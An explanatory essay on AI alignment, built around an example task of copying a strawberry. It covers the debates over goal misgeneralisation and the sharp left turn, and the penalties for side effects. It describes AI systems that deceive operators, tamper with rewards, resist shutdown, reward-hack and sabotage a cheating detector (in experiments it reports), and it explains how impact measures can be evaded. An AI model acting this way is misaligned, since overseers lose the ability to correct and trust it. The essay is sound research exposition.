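A company with a system clever enough to copy a strawberry would still have to get the system to pursue that task rather than something else. Developers currently do this by training. They write a loss function, a formula that scores the system's outputs, and an algorithm called gradient descent adjusts the system's internal numbers a little at a time to improve the score. In point 16 of MIRI's text of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says that even very hard training on a simple, exact formula does not put that formula inside the system as a goal that it keeps pursuing in new surroundings.

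Pope accepts much of this. He thinks training on an objective almost never gives a system the goal of maximising that objective. Water runs downhill, which lowers its gravitational energy, but it doesn't dig out lakebeds to get lower still. Language models likewise predict text without acting to make the text more predictable. So the two sides mostly disagree about what a trained system will pursue instead, and whether its makers can choose it.

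### Many goals, one training record

Imagine that the company trains its system in a simulated laboratory. A camera points at the plate, and a program pays a reward of 1 if it counts two matching strawberries and 0 if it does not. After a million runs, the system earns the reward nearly every time. Several goals would account for this record:

| What the system might value | Why it did well in training | What it might do with more power |
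|---|---|---|
| Two matching strawberries on the plate | Real fruit earned the reward | Make the strawberries |
| A camera image of two matching strawberries | The camera showed whatever was on the plate | Hold a photograph in front of the lens |
| A reward of 1 | The program paid out for the image | Take over the program and guard it |
| Its operators' approval | They approved of successful runs | Deceive them, if that is easier than growing fruit |
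| Red surfaces and tidy rows of cells | Successful runs contained plenty of both | Make a great many of them |

Gradient descent uses only the score. Two goals that lead to the same actions in every run earn the same rewards, so the rewards give no basis for preferring either. Yudkowsky's point 17 is that, more generally, developers have no systematic way to put a particular property inside a system or to check that it is there. They can only reward outward behaviour, and a system that was trying to fool them could also behave well.

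The result depends on more than the record, because training finds some goals more easily than others. A commenter in a later debate suggested asking which goal would be simplest to express for a system that already has a detailed picture of the world. If "strawberry" is a basic part of that picture and "the image this camera will return" takes longer to specify, training may favour the goal about the fruit. If the system has learned a lot about how people grade it, a goal about the camera image or the reward may be just as simple to express. Neither side has shown which case is more common, so the argument from many goals establishes that there is a risk but not how large it is.

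The psychiatrist and essayist Scott Alexander raised a human version of the problem in a published conversation with Yudkowsky. A child whose parents punish him for stealing could learn "don't steal" or "don't get caught stealing", and most children learn at least some of the first. Alexander suggested that this is because five-year-olds are bad at avoiding detection, so "never steal" works better for them than "steal if nobody will notice", and many people never revisit the rule when they become cleverer. If AIs learned in this way, developers could instil honesty before a system was clever enough to get away with cheating.

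Yudkowsky replied that children bring a lot of machinery to the lesson. Some animals grow thicker fur in cold weather, but the instructions for growing it are in the animal, and a different species would just be cold. He thought moral training works on children in a similar way, by activating parts that evolution had already supplied. He estimated how compact these parts must be:

- The human genome has 3 billion base pairs, each one of four possibilities, which comes to about 750 megabytes.
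- If 90% of this is junk, 75 megabytes remain.
- If a tenth of the remainder controls the wiring of the brain, everything innate about human morality has to fit into about 7.5 megabytes, along with every other instinct.

Those instructions evolved through slow selection among small changes, in a world of favours, reputations and cheats. Gradient descent directly adjusts a far larger set of numbers, so Yudkowsky sees no reason to expect it to produce the same parts. This is a good reason not to assume that an AI will learn as a child does, but it doesn't show that the AI will learn "don't get caught" instead. Yudkowsky also allowed that Alexander's mechanism could work in other cases. For example, a child who learned never to press a red button might never find out that pressing it is fine as long as he also presses a blue one.

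Yudkowsky also described conditions under which training might work. The environment in which people use the system has to match the training environment, and nothing the system does during training can harm the operators or break the larger setup. The loss function has to capture everything the operators want, and the system must not exceed human-level general intelligence. He said developers who met these conditions "could possibly get away with" it, and he thought a game like Minecraft might qualify. The strawberry task does not meet them because the company cannot simulate biology that nobody has worked out, its camera does not measure whether the AI has done anything else, and people don't know how to do the task, which is why Yudkowsky chose it.

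### Strawberries or the reading of strawberries

A more careful company could try to write a reward that is given only for real strawberries. Yudkowsky expects this to fail, for reasons he gives in points 18 to 20 of MIRI's text. Developers have to calculate a reward from something they can measure, such as pixels, weight, a chemical test or a person's rating, and a capable system could interfere with any step between the fruit and the reward. So even a system that had learned to value exactly what its trainers rewarded would be dangerous, because it could also get a high reward by deceiving the people who assign it or by replacing them.

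Arbital had already described an AI that seeks the button press instead of the fruit. Yudkowsky makes the broader claim in point 19 that nobody knows a function of webcam input that is satisfied only in worlds where the people outside the webcam's view are safe. He regards this as a fact about the world that better AI designs would not change. However good the readings are, some possible arrangement of matter would produce them and leave everyone dead.

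More instruments would help against a weak system. If the company added scales, a microscope and a sensor for the smell of strawberries, forging every reading might be harder than growing the fruit. But a system that values the readings has a reason to protect them after the fruit is on the plate. It might make two perfect strawberries, which the company would see as a complete success, and then prevent anyone from ever moving the plate, unplugging the camera or changing the program.

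The difficulty remains when humans judge the results because, as Yudkowsky argues in point 20, people make regular, predictable mistakes. If inspectors examine the skin of each strawberry closely but seldom cut through to the core, a system that predicts their verdicts well will learn that the core hardly affects those verdicts. More training on their verdicts would teach it their mistakes more exactly.

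Human beings are a partial counterexample to this. A mother who wants her son to be safe would not be satisfied by a forged message saying that he was, even though she learns about his safety only through her senses. Yudkowsky concedes that people's goals refer at least partly to the outside world. He says that a trained system could develop such goals by accident, but that nobody knows how to give it a particular one deliberately. His claim is about the methods available when he wrote, and it would be wrong if training on strawberries reliably produced goals about the strawberries themselves.

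### Errors that the world corrects

Yudkowsky expects a system's knowledge to hold up better in new situations than its goals. Suppose the system wrongly believes that strawberry cells stick together without help. Its fruit falls apart, its predictions fail and training corrects the belief. The correction also helps with raspberries, because the same biology applies. Now suppose the system has true beliefs but values the camera image rather than the fruit itself. Its fruit is still excellent, so it gets the reward and training doesn't correct the goal. In point 21, Yudkowsky says that reality "hits back" at false beliefs, but not at goals that match the trainers' wishes only in the cases they test.

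According to point 22, powerful thinking also has a fairly simple common core, which is why the same species could learn to hunt, farm and walk on the Moon. Soares compares this core to a well that many different kinds of training push a system into. The well doesn't determine the system's goals, and no second well draws those goals towards the ones its makers prefer. The pessimists conclude that once a system's abilities start to extend far beyond its training, they extend further than its alignment does.

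Developers can also correct the system. If it holds up a photograph, they can withhold the reward. Pope thinks the remedy for learned bad habits is basically not to reward bad actions, though he does not claim that this is easy. It works for bad actions that occur in training and that people recognise. Yudkowsky's argument concerns actions that a system takes only once it has new options, so they disagree about how far a lesson learned from the photograph would generalise. A system might learn never to forge evidence, or it might learn only never to use photographs.

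### What evolution did

The pessimists' main evidence that goals fail to carry over comes from human evolution. Natural selection shaped our ancestors only for inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly an organism's success in passing on its genes through its own offspring and those of its relatives. Yet hardly anyone pursues it. Soares points out that apes ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, and could not have reasoned about genetic fitness. Humans can, but they didn't start eating and having sex for the sake of their genes. They invented condoms, and they would fight anyone who tried to take away their enjoyment of good food.

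A strawberry-copying AI could go wrong in the same way. It might come to like red surfaces and tidy rows of cells because both accompanied success in training. Later it might become clever enough to understand that its makers had wanted only two strawberries. It would still carry on making red surfaces, just as people know about genetic fitness but pursue other things.

The timing of the human case also worries Yudkowsky. In MIRI's text, he describes the rise of modern humans as a process of about 50,000 years, with farming introduced some 40,000 years in. Even farming didn't immediately break the link between human desires and genetic fitness, so someone inspecting the process at that point would have seen little cause for concern. Contraception and much other technology arrived in a burst near the end, when many of the conditions that had kept desire and fitness together failed at about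 the same time.

### The sharp left turn

Soares expects AI to go through a similar burst. He thinks some team will build an AI that generalises so well that it masters physics, bioengineering and psychology, probably without specific training for its most skilled feats. He calls this the "sharp left turn" and predicts that the system's trained good behaviour will not extend to the new fields, even though its abilities will. The turn need not involve an AI that improves its own design, since humans left the other animals far behind without being able to redesign their brains.

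He illustrates the turn with an imaginary team called OpenMind:

1. OpenMind trains its AI in many video games and simulations, and finds it easy to make the AI pursue goals that the operators describe in English.
2. It trains the AI to let certain "operator" characters remove it from games, to refrain from strip-mining in Minecraft and to answer moral questions correctly.
3. All of this works, and the staff decide that alignment was easy.
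4. The AI takes the sharp left turn. It still avoids wishful thinking, as OpenMind trained it to do, but it no longer accepts shutdown, and it deceives the operators when that is useful.

The two lessons differ because avoiding wishful thinking helps with almost any goal, whereas accepting shutdown interferes with almost any goal. If OpenMind then asked for two strawberries, the AI would apply all its skill at weighing evidence to growing cells. But its habit of leaving games on request would be narrow, and its reasoning about how to get what it wanted would count against following that habit.

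Soares says he is summarising his position rather than arguing for it, and the story does assume the result. OpenMind's staff might have trained either a reflex or a system that cared about what its operators wanted, and the two would look alike until step 4. Soares also anticipates the complaint that no evidence could prove him wrong. He says he could change his mind if we understood intelligence better at a technical level, or if AIs passed certain thresholds of ability without taking the turn, but he can't name those thresholds in advance. He admits that sceptics are therefore likely to remain sceptical until it is too late, and says he doesn't find this convenient. On this view, good behaviour in today's AIs is only weak evidence against the turn, so the case for the turn has to rest on the theory and the human example.

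### Whether evolution is a good model

Pope (2023) replies in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that the human burst had causes peculiar to evolution. Each generation of animals performs many billions of steps of learning, but that learning is lost when the animals die, and natural selection only slightly changes the mix of inherited traits. Humans avoided this waste by using culture to pass on what they had learned. Pope thinks that this explains the burst, and that AI training has no comparable waste to eliminate, since gradient descent stores what a system learns and developers can keep it.

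Pope separately argues that evolution could act on the genome, which sets up a person's learning process, but had very little direct influence on what each person came to value. Yudkowsky uses ice cream as an example of a desire that goes beyond anything in the ancestral environment. In Pope's view, modern ice-cream eaters are new learners whose brains have rewarded them for eating ice cream since childhood, not hunter-gatherers who learned to want gazelle and then found themselves in a city. The hunter-gatherer and the city-dweller are the products of two training runs, so the difference between them does not show how one trained system behaves in a new environment.

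Pope also observes that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution had no way to make them value it. An AI trained on much of what people have written would have the concepts of a strawberry and a customer's order while developers were still shaping its goals. This difference seriously weakens the analogy, because Soares's own account depends on the apes' inability to reason about fitness.

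Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, notes in *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* that Pope claims only that evolution is evidence for neither side. Others thought it still supported the pessimists a little. One reader of *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* accepted that culture explains the human burst of progress, but suspected that AIs would have their own once they understood enough to make far better use of everything they had read. Another pointed to AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at board games within days by playing against itself. The language models of 2023 could not improve themselves without limit in that way, and he suggested that a sudden jump might follow if somebody made it work. An opponent replied that this would be one more improvement among many, with no particular reason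 to be sudden.

Another critic objected on biological grounds. Animals have many ways to pass on what they have acquired, such as teaching their young or building beaver dams, so it would be surprising if no species before humans had exploited such a large and easy gain. If that is right, culture may not explain the whole burst.

In his comments on Soares, Richard Ngo objected more generally that AI training will resemble evolution in some ways and differ from it in others, and that any solution to alignment will exploit at least one of the differences. Citing the human case alone doesn't show whether a plan exploits a real difference. He also asked whether raising a child counts as an example of developing an intelligence. If it does, there are many examples instead of one, and most of them turned out better.

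### Skill without a goal

Ngo also asked Soares why an AI wouldn't learn the logical structure of solving scientific problems long before it learned the structure of pursuing goals coherently, which includes avoiding shutdown. He understood Yudkowsky to believe that the two structures are basically the same, and answered with an analogy. Before the industrial revolution, somebody might have argued that matter and energy are the same thing at a deep level, so people who learned to harness superhuman amounts of energy would soon make superhuman amounts of matter. The premise is true, but the conclusion is false because making even a little matter takes so much energy.

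Yudkowsky's own account of existing systems gives Ngo some support. In their conversation about what it takes for a machine to have a goal, Alexander and Yudkowsky consider a blender. Being good at blending apples does not give it a goal, but Yudkowsky would start to think it had one if it spat out oranges, pushed itself off the counter and broke into the fridge for apples, and did this in several different houses. By this standard, he judged that GPT-2, an early language model, pursued goals far less than a person does, and that AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, pursued them only within the game. A system's ability and the degree to which it pursues goals can therefore differ considerably.

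An AI might then answer every question about strawberry cells very well without ever trying to produce a strawberry. Biologists would have to decide what to ask next, notice when an experiment had failed and choose another approach. This is a reasonable hope for a project that keeps people in charge, like the plan with a thousand researchers. It helps less if the AI has to finish the job itself, because a system that keeps finding ways around unexpected obstacles to producing the same two strawberries has begun to resemble the blender in the fridge.

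### What chatbots already understand

In a 2017 talk, Soares used a scene from the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this a fairly realistic depiction of AI. Six years later, people could ask GPT-4 to help fill a cauldron and expect it to know when to stop. Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, thought the pessimists should become more hopeful as a result. His essay, *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, distinguishes three achievements:

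- An AI understands what people value, though it might keep this to itself or lie about it.
- People have a function they can consult, which tells them how good an outcome would be.
- An AI cares about bringing good outcomes about.

Barnett agrees that MIRI never doubted the first and always thought the third was hard. But he found passages in which its researchers also treated the second as hard, and he argues that GPT-4 came close to solving it. GPT-4 could tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person could, and would explain its answers on request. It also did what people meant, even when they worded their instructions badly. He does not claim that it cared about human values.

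Yudkowsky replied that since 1996 he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict which outcomes people would approve of. He thought the complexity of human wishes mattered because developers have to get the whole of a wish into an AI's preferences by an unreliable process, and a complicated wish gives them more to get wrong. Accurate predictions are not enough, because a model might write a flawless essay on what people mean by "two strawberries and nothing else" without preferring that outcome, just as a historian can explain a religion without believing in it.

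A defender of Yudkowsky compared Barnett's function to a program that dials a random phone number and asks whoever answers what is good. The program is short, but nobody thinks it solves alignment. Critics found the comparison unfair because a stranger on the phone is slow and knows nothing about the decision, whereas a language model could be part of the AI's own thinking and judge each step as it happened. Using a model this way does make it easier to point at things in the world, because developers could refer to the model's concept of a strawberry instead of a pattern of pixels. But the model's verdict would then be another reading, and a system that searched through billions of plans for the one the model rated highest might find one that fooled the model. Soares replied to Barnett that sensible answers to everyday dilemmas do not single out a target that stays good when a powerful system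 pursues it with all its ability.

Others asked how anybody could know that GPT-4 merely predicted human preferences and did not have them. One participant, who mostly sided with MIRI, was willing to say that current language models do care about people's preferences. His question was whether much more powerful AIs would still do so in new situations and under far greater pressure to get results, without also caring about other things. He said he would become more optimistic if developers could build models that resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) without separate filters on inputs and outputs. This standard is useful because people can check it before anyone builds a superintelligence.

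One of Yudkowsky's colleagues admitted they hadn't expected AIs to use language so well so early. Yudkowsky said language models gave him a little hope, but the success of deep learning made him much more pessimistic because nobody can see what happens inside such systems. He added that the concepts he would want to instil, such as low impact, aren't in the training data because they aren't part of everyday life. A commenter replied that the training data does include these concepts, because people write about them.

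Barnett's observation matters most for timing. If an AI understands an instruction before it is powerful enough to resist correction, developers have time to attach its goals to that understanding. Evolution could never do this with genetic fitness. The goals might also not need to be very human-like. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* compares an AI with strange motives to an image classifier, which makes mistakes no person would make but can still be reliable enough to use on unfamiliar pictures. But the essay also says it is extremely dangerous to rely on strange motives to keep a smarter-than-human AI from seeking power over humans.

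### Two experiments on trained language models

By 2025, researchers could observe behaviour trained in one area spreading to others in real systems. Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for programming help and the assistant supplied code with security holes, without mentioning them. On a selected set of questions about other subjects, the model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including some saying that AIs should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. A model trained on the same insecure code, but with the user requesting it for a computer security class, did not become misaligned.

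The main result supports Yudkowsky's claim that rewarding an outward behaviour does not settle what forms inside, because training one narrow habit caused a much broader change. The comparison fits Pope's view better, because the same code had a different effect when it had an innocent purpose. The model therefore seems to have learned what the examples implied about the assistant's character. If bad character can spread from narrow examples, perhaps good character can too, although this experiment did not test that. A model that answers acceptably four times out of five is also far from pursuing a goal single-mindedly.

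The second experiment is closer to the case of the camera and the plate. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that Anthropic trained on programming tasks, with a reward when its code passed automatic tests. The model could cheat by writing a program that exited early with a signal that meant success. The researchers gave it documents describing such tricks and chose tasks from Anthropic's real training that they knew were vulnerable. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time it started to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on the code for an AI safety project, 12% of the time it tried to sabotage a tool for detecting cheating.

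Standard safety training with chat-style prompts then made the model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved in tasks where it had to act on its own. OpenMind's staff made the same mistake of treating good behaviour in one setting as evidence about another. Here, though, the safeguards failed without any leap in ability, and the researchers noticed. They also found an easy partial remedy. When they told the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable, it still cheated almost every time, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%. The reward was the same in both cases, so how the model generalised from it depended heavily on how the instructions framed the cheating. That gives developers more influence over a system's goals than points 16 to 22 suggest, at least while the system is too weak to stop them from trying again.

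## Keeping the system from doing anything else

Suppose training has worked, and the system values two matching strawberries rather than a photograph of them. The task is finite, but the system can never be quite certain it has succeeded, because a microscope might be faulty or someone might knock the plate over. Each further safeguard makes success slightly more likely, so instrumental convergence can turn this small task into a very large one.

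Suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0. Under plan A, the system makes the strawberries, puts them on the plate and stops, with a 0.99 chance of success. Under plan B, it also seizes laboratories, computers and power stations so that it can guard the strawberries and keep rechecking them, which raises the chance to 0.9999. A maximiser, a system that always picks the plan with the highest expected value, picks B even though the gain is less than one percentage point, because the goal includes no penalty for the seizures.

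Developers could add a price. Suppose they can measure each plan's impact on the world, and that A has an impact of 1, B has an impact of 1,000 and doing nothing has an impact of 0. They subtract k times the impact from each plan's value:

- Plan A scores 0.99 − k.
- Plan B scores 0.9999 − 1,000k.
- Doing nothing scores 0.

Plan A beats plan B if k is above about 0.00001, and it beats doing nothing if k is below 0.99. The top of this range is about 100,000 times the bottom, so developers who chose 0.003 could be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction and still get the right plan. But the range depends entirely on the impact figures, and other ways of measuring impact give very different ones:

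| How developers measure impact | Plan A | Plan B | Values of k for which A wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1 | 1,000 | 0.00001 to 0.99 |
| They add 1,000 to both plans for the effects of the new biotechnology | 1,001 | 2,000 | 0.00001 to 0.001 |
| They add 100,000 for those effects | 100,001 | 101,000 | None |
| They count everything a plan affects, however slightly, up to a maximum of 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | None |
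| They count only lasting changes, and B's extra resources let the system reverse most of its own | 1 | 0.5 | None |

In the third row, developers who start with a large k and slowly reduce it see the system do nothing for a long time and then choose B. In the last row, the penalty favours B.

*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) describes low impact as the "do nothing else" part of the strawberry task. To calculate its impact, a system needs a default world for comparison, a measure of how far the actual world differs from it, and a model that predicts what the system's actions will do. Researchers have found problems with all three.

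### A world in which nobody switched the AI on

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) propose a general form of the same kind of subtraction in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*. They limit what an AI can gain from its task but not the penalty for its impact, so a large enough impact outweighs any success. Their default is a world in which the AI was never successfully switched on. To give that world a definite probability, they imagine sending the starting signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI then has to keep the world where the signal gets through close to the world where it is blocked.

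The worlds with the AI on and off will differ in the position of nearly every atom, so the comparison has to be coarser. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest "twenty billion questions" about details such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night sky at the South Pole and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. For every possible set of answers, the AI estimates the set's probability if the AI is on and if it is off. The penalty is the largest difference between the two probabilities. No single question matters much, but they hope that an AI could not gain great power without changing some of the answers. An AI that already controlled the world could set the answers as it liked, so the penalty has to deter it before then.

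Using probabilities also keeps unpredictable effects out of the penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter eats apricots instead of biscuits and, partly for that reason, changes the result. The effect is large, but nobody could have predicted it, so it should not count against the AI.

They are much less confident about choosing the weight of the penalty, which is k in the strawberry example. Developers could lower the weight in a million cautious steps while the AI does nothing, and the next step could skip the safe range and make the AI dangerous. There may be no safe range at all, because the first strawberry copied cell for cell would certainly make the news, and the news that an AI had done something could itself affect economic policy, philosophy and the development of later AIs.

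Armstrong and Levinstein suggest ways to exempt a chosen effect from the penalty. If an AI gives stock-market tips, the penalty could compare only worlds in which its owners get rich, with or without its help. A random pick from a thousand stocks would be the best one time in a thousand, so the world where they get rich without the AI is lucky but otherwise normal. This doesn't work well for the strawberry task because nobody else can do it. If two such strawberries appeared without the AI, the most likely reason would be that somebody had built another machine just as powerful, which would make that world a poor baseline.

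Another suggestion uses two AIs to aim a laser at an approaching asteroid. One supplies the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical. Each assumes that the other is switched off, so it expects the laser to miss whatever answer it gives. In fact both are running, and their combined answers aim the laser correctly and save the Earth. The arrangement fails if either AI can observe that the other is running. It might suit a problem that people can divide into two halves that are each useless alone, but it would be hard to keep an AI that has to run a laboratory from discovering the other AI.

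### The choice of baseline

Researchers have tested simpler measures in gridworlds, small simulated rooms in which an agent moves one square at a time. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) proposes penalising an agent for making outcomes unreachable. Suppose a robot that does nothing could still put a room into any of twenty arrangements. If it breaks a vase, it can never again bring about the ten that include the intact vase, so the penalty is the average loss across all twenty, or 0.5. A cruder measure depends only on whether the robot could return the room to its default arrangement. It gives the same maximum penalty for one broken vase as for a hundred, so a robot that has broken one has no reason to spare the rest.

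The results depended heavily on the baseline, the default state with which the agent compares the present one:

| Baseline | What went wrong | What it could mean for the strawberries |
|---|---|---|
| The world as it was at the start | The agent took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt so that a hungry customer could not eat it | The system stops its operators from eating the strawberries |
| The world as it would be if the agent had never acted | The agent rescued a vase from the end of a belt, collected its reward and put the vase back to be smashed | The system makes the strawberries, gets the credit and destroys them |
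| The world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action | It passed both tests, but it can miss slow effects and excuses any damage that would also follow from doing nothing | The system neglects a tank that will leak next month |

In two tests, a penalty intended to make agents careful made them behave worse. In the sushi test, an agent scored 0.8 without a penalty, where 1 is the best possible behaviour, and 0 with relative reachability and the first baseline. In the vase test, an agent scored 0.98 without a penalty and 0 with the usual version of relative reachability and the second baseline.

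The second failure is called offsetting. Arbital's *Low impact* gives a worse example, in which an AI cures cancer and then kills enough people to keep the annual number of deaths the same. Naiff and Goel point out that some offsetting is useful, since a robot that opens the front door to fetch the groceries should also close it. A rule against all offsetting would therefore also be wrong. The trouble usually comes when other people have already started to rely on the change.

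The third baseline avoids offsetting because the agent is penalized for each change only once, when it makes it. To detect slow effects, the agent can compare simulations of what would happen after it acts and after it does nothing. But doing nothing can cause harm. An agent driving along a winding road would crash if it stopped steering. Krakovna and colleagues note that such an agent would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Similarly, a system halfway through growing living tissue might have pumps that it could not safely leave unattended.

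Any baseline of inaction has a further problem when there are several AIs. If two systems have the same task and each would finish the work if the other stopped, each can reason that its own work makes no difference, an observation *Low impact* credits to Armstrong. Both could then calculate an impact of almost zero while together transforming the world.

Krakovna and colleagues do not claim to have solved the problem. Their measure compares every state with every other, which is impractical in anything more complex than a gridworld. They also tried eight weights for each penalty and kept the one that gave the best behaviour after 10,000 practice runs. Developers of a dangerous system could not choose its weight this way, because some of the practice runs would be disasters.

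### Counting gains in power

Relative reachability, in its usual form, penalises a system only for making states of the world harder to reach. Plan B might incur very little penalty, because a system that owns power stations and laboratories can reach more states than before. Alex Turner, who doubts that a trained mind would stop once it had reached its goal, helped develop a measure that also penalises gains in ability.

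*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) calls the method attainable utility preservation. The agent has some auxiliary goals besides its task. Before each action, it estimates how well it could achieve each of these goals after acting and after doing nothing for one step. It adds up the sizes of the differences, whether gains or losses, and divides by the total for doing nothing. Developers multiply this penalty by a weight and subtract the result from the reward for the task. Suppose a factory robot has three auxiliary goals and could score 10 on each after doing nothing. If it breaks a machine and the scores become 10, 4 and 7, the penalty is 9 ÷ 30, or 0.3. If it takes over the factory and all three scores become 20, the penalty is 30 ÷ 30, or 1.

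The full method passed all five gridworld tests, which included pushing a crate without wedging it in a corner and not bumping into a person, while an ordinary learning agent passed two. The auxiliary goals were random, and in one test five were enough. This is encouraging because it suggests developers need not list everything they care about. Breaking things and seizing things both affect many goals, including ones nobody thought to write down.

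The penalty's weight still mattered. In these tests, reaching the goal ended the run and left the agent unable to achieve anything else, so finishing always carried a penalty of exactly 1. With any weight above 1, the agent never finished. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) later used the method in much larger worlds based on the Game of Life, a simulation in which patterns of cells grow and die. One random auxiliary goal was enough for the agent to complete its task and avoid many but not all side effects.

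A capable system could also get around the penalty. The measure covers only what the system itself can do, so the system might build a second machine to do the seizing. Naiff and Goel, drawing on Armstrong's work, explain that this can defeat any rule against the system gaining power, provided that the system does not control the second machine. The system could also persuade a person to act for it. A rule that penalises only losses avoids this problem, but a powerful enough system can do great damage while keeping all its own options. And because the system calculates impact from its own model of the world, it might lower the calculated impact by changing that model instead of its plan.

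In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) formalize the problem that such penalties might be solving as that of an agent that does not yet know what people want but will learn it later. They prove that the agent's best policy balances the reward it expects now against its ability to carry out a range of tasks once it knows. Such an agent has a good reason not to wreck the laboratory, but it also has a reason to keep its own power, and they warn that it might then prevent people from correcting it.

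### Trying less hard

Other proposals limit how hard the system tries. The simplest is a satisficer, which accepts any plan that is good enough. If the threshold is a 0.98 chance of success, both plans pass, and nothing prevents the system from choosing plan B. Arbital adds that a satisficer could turn itself into a maximiser, since that would be good enough too. A low-impact system has a related fault if it tries as hard as possible to minimise its impact, because it will search for every loophole in the impact measure. Arbital's ideal is a system that paints one car pink, keeps the other effects reasonably small and says "Okay done". Nobody had a formal description of such a system that would also prevent it from building a successor that tries harder.

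Jessica Taylor proposed a more exact limit, the quantilizer, in 2016. It takes plans from a trusted source, such as the things a person might do, and chooses at random from the best few per cent. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the trusted source to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. Someone who picks an apple at random will very probably get a good one, but a system that searches as hard as possible for the best plan might end up choosing among only bad plans.

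Suppose the source contains a million plans and one is catastrophic. If that plan ranks first, a maximiser will always choose it. A quantilizer that draws at random from the best 1% chooses among 10,000 plans, so its chance of drawing the catastrophic one is 1 in 10,000. In general, a catastrophic plan is at most 100 times as likely to be drawn from the best 1% as from the whole source.

The strawberry task is a hard case for this method. Nobody knows how to do it, so perhaps one plan in a trillion from a human source would succeed. To have a reasonable chance of success, the system would have to draw from roughly the best trillionth of plans, which could multiply the risk of catastrophe by a trillion. The protection then works only if catastrophic plans are much rarer in the source than successful ones, which would be hard to check. *Embedded Agency* also raises the question of where a trusted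 source would come from. Repeated choices add to the risk. If a project needed 10,000 separate choices, each with a 1 in 10,000 risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 63%.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, does not expect general limits on effort to be worthwhile, because they make a system worse at all its planning, not just the harmful part. It discusses a narrower limit on how far ahead the system plans. Developers ignore any results that come after a set time, so training does not reward schemes that succeed only later. The paper cites Farquhar and colleagues (2025), who trained language-model agents this way, with an overseer approving or rejecting their actions. The agents avoided cheating that needed several steps. This is promising for programming, where an overseer can often tell whether a step makes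 sense. But a strawberry takes weeks to grow, so an overseer who does not know how to copy one would have to judge each step before seeing the fruit.

Competition could also discourage developers from using these methods. *best reasons for pessimism about impact measures* says that they require extra computation and slow adjustment of the penalty, and suggests that it may be much harder to get useful work out of low-impact agents. A company that feared its rivals would be tempted to set k low.

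### Where "nothing else" ends

All these methods need some account of which effects belong to the job. If an AI paints every car pink, people will notice, and it would be absurd for the AI to damage their eyesight to prevent that. So developers might exempt any effect that follows from finishing the job. But if the AI used self-replicating machines to apply the paint, their later spread would also be exempt. *Low impact* points out that people accept the first effect and reject the second because one is okay and the other is bad. If the AI has to learn that distinction, low impact loses much of its advantage over teaching human values directly.

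Physical size does not separate acceptable side effects from unacceptable ones either. Naiff and Goel describe an argument of Armstrong's about an AI whose work has very slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will noticeably shift the orbits of the planets over a billion years. Killing every human being would displace a trivial amount of mass in comparison, so an AI that measured its impact by mass displaced would put correcting the orbits ahead of keeping people alive.

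*Low impact* considers counting only unusual consequences as impact. Most ways of painting cars pink result in people noticing, but few result in machines that consume the world, so an AI could avoid whatever is unusual for its task. The article's counterexample is an AI asked to shut down a nuclear power station. People would want it to prevent any radiation leak, even if a typical shutdown releases a little.

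But the boundary may not have to be exact. Naiff and Goel argue that impact is easier to learn than value because people agree about it more. Gandhi and Hitler would have agreed that invading Poland would have a large impact, but not on whether it was a good idea. A system can also err on the side of caution by treating an action as high-impact if anyone would. It would then ask for permission too often, which is annoying but not fatal. *Low impact* suggests that a good measure could be used to list a plan's largest effects for the operators to approve, even if it did not distinguish good effects from bad ones. For copying strawberries in a closed room, a short list of permitted effects seems feasible.

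A pivotal act is harder to fit within such a list. It is meant to change the whole future, so its intended effects would be far larger than its side effects. An AI that tried to minimise its total impact would therefore have a reason to make the act fail. Developers would have to exempt the intended effects, but if the act disables computers all over the world, almost any effect might count as intended.

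In his exchange with Yudkowsky on Arbital, Christiano wanted AIs to learn from people what not to do. Operators would reject plans with huge side effects, and the AI would learn to avoid them. Developers of today's AI agents have largely taken this approach. They describe the job to a language model in words, train it to comply and restrict its access to other systems, so there is now some evidence about how well this works.

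### Agents that leave their assigned task

Researchers have begun to apply the older penalties to language models. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts attainable utility preservation by having several weaker overseers score each action an agent might take. The penalty is the total difference between those scores and the scores for a cautious default. Its weight rises after every harmful action and falls a little after every harmless one, so nobody has to guess it in advance. On programming tasks, the weaker overseers restrained a stronger, deliberately misaligned agent, and the rate of violations stayed close to the chosen target. This addresses the problem of choosing k, but only where people can survive the failures and count them. With a target of 1%, an agent that took 10,000 actions would still commit about 100 violations.

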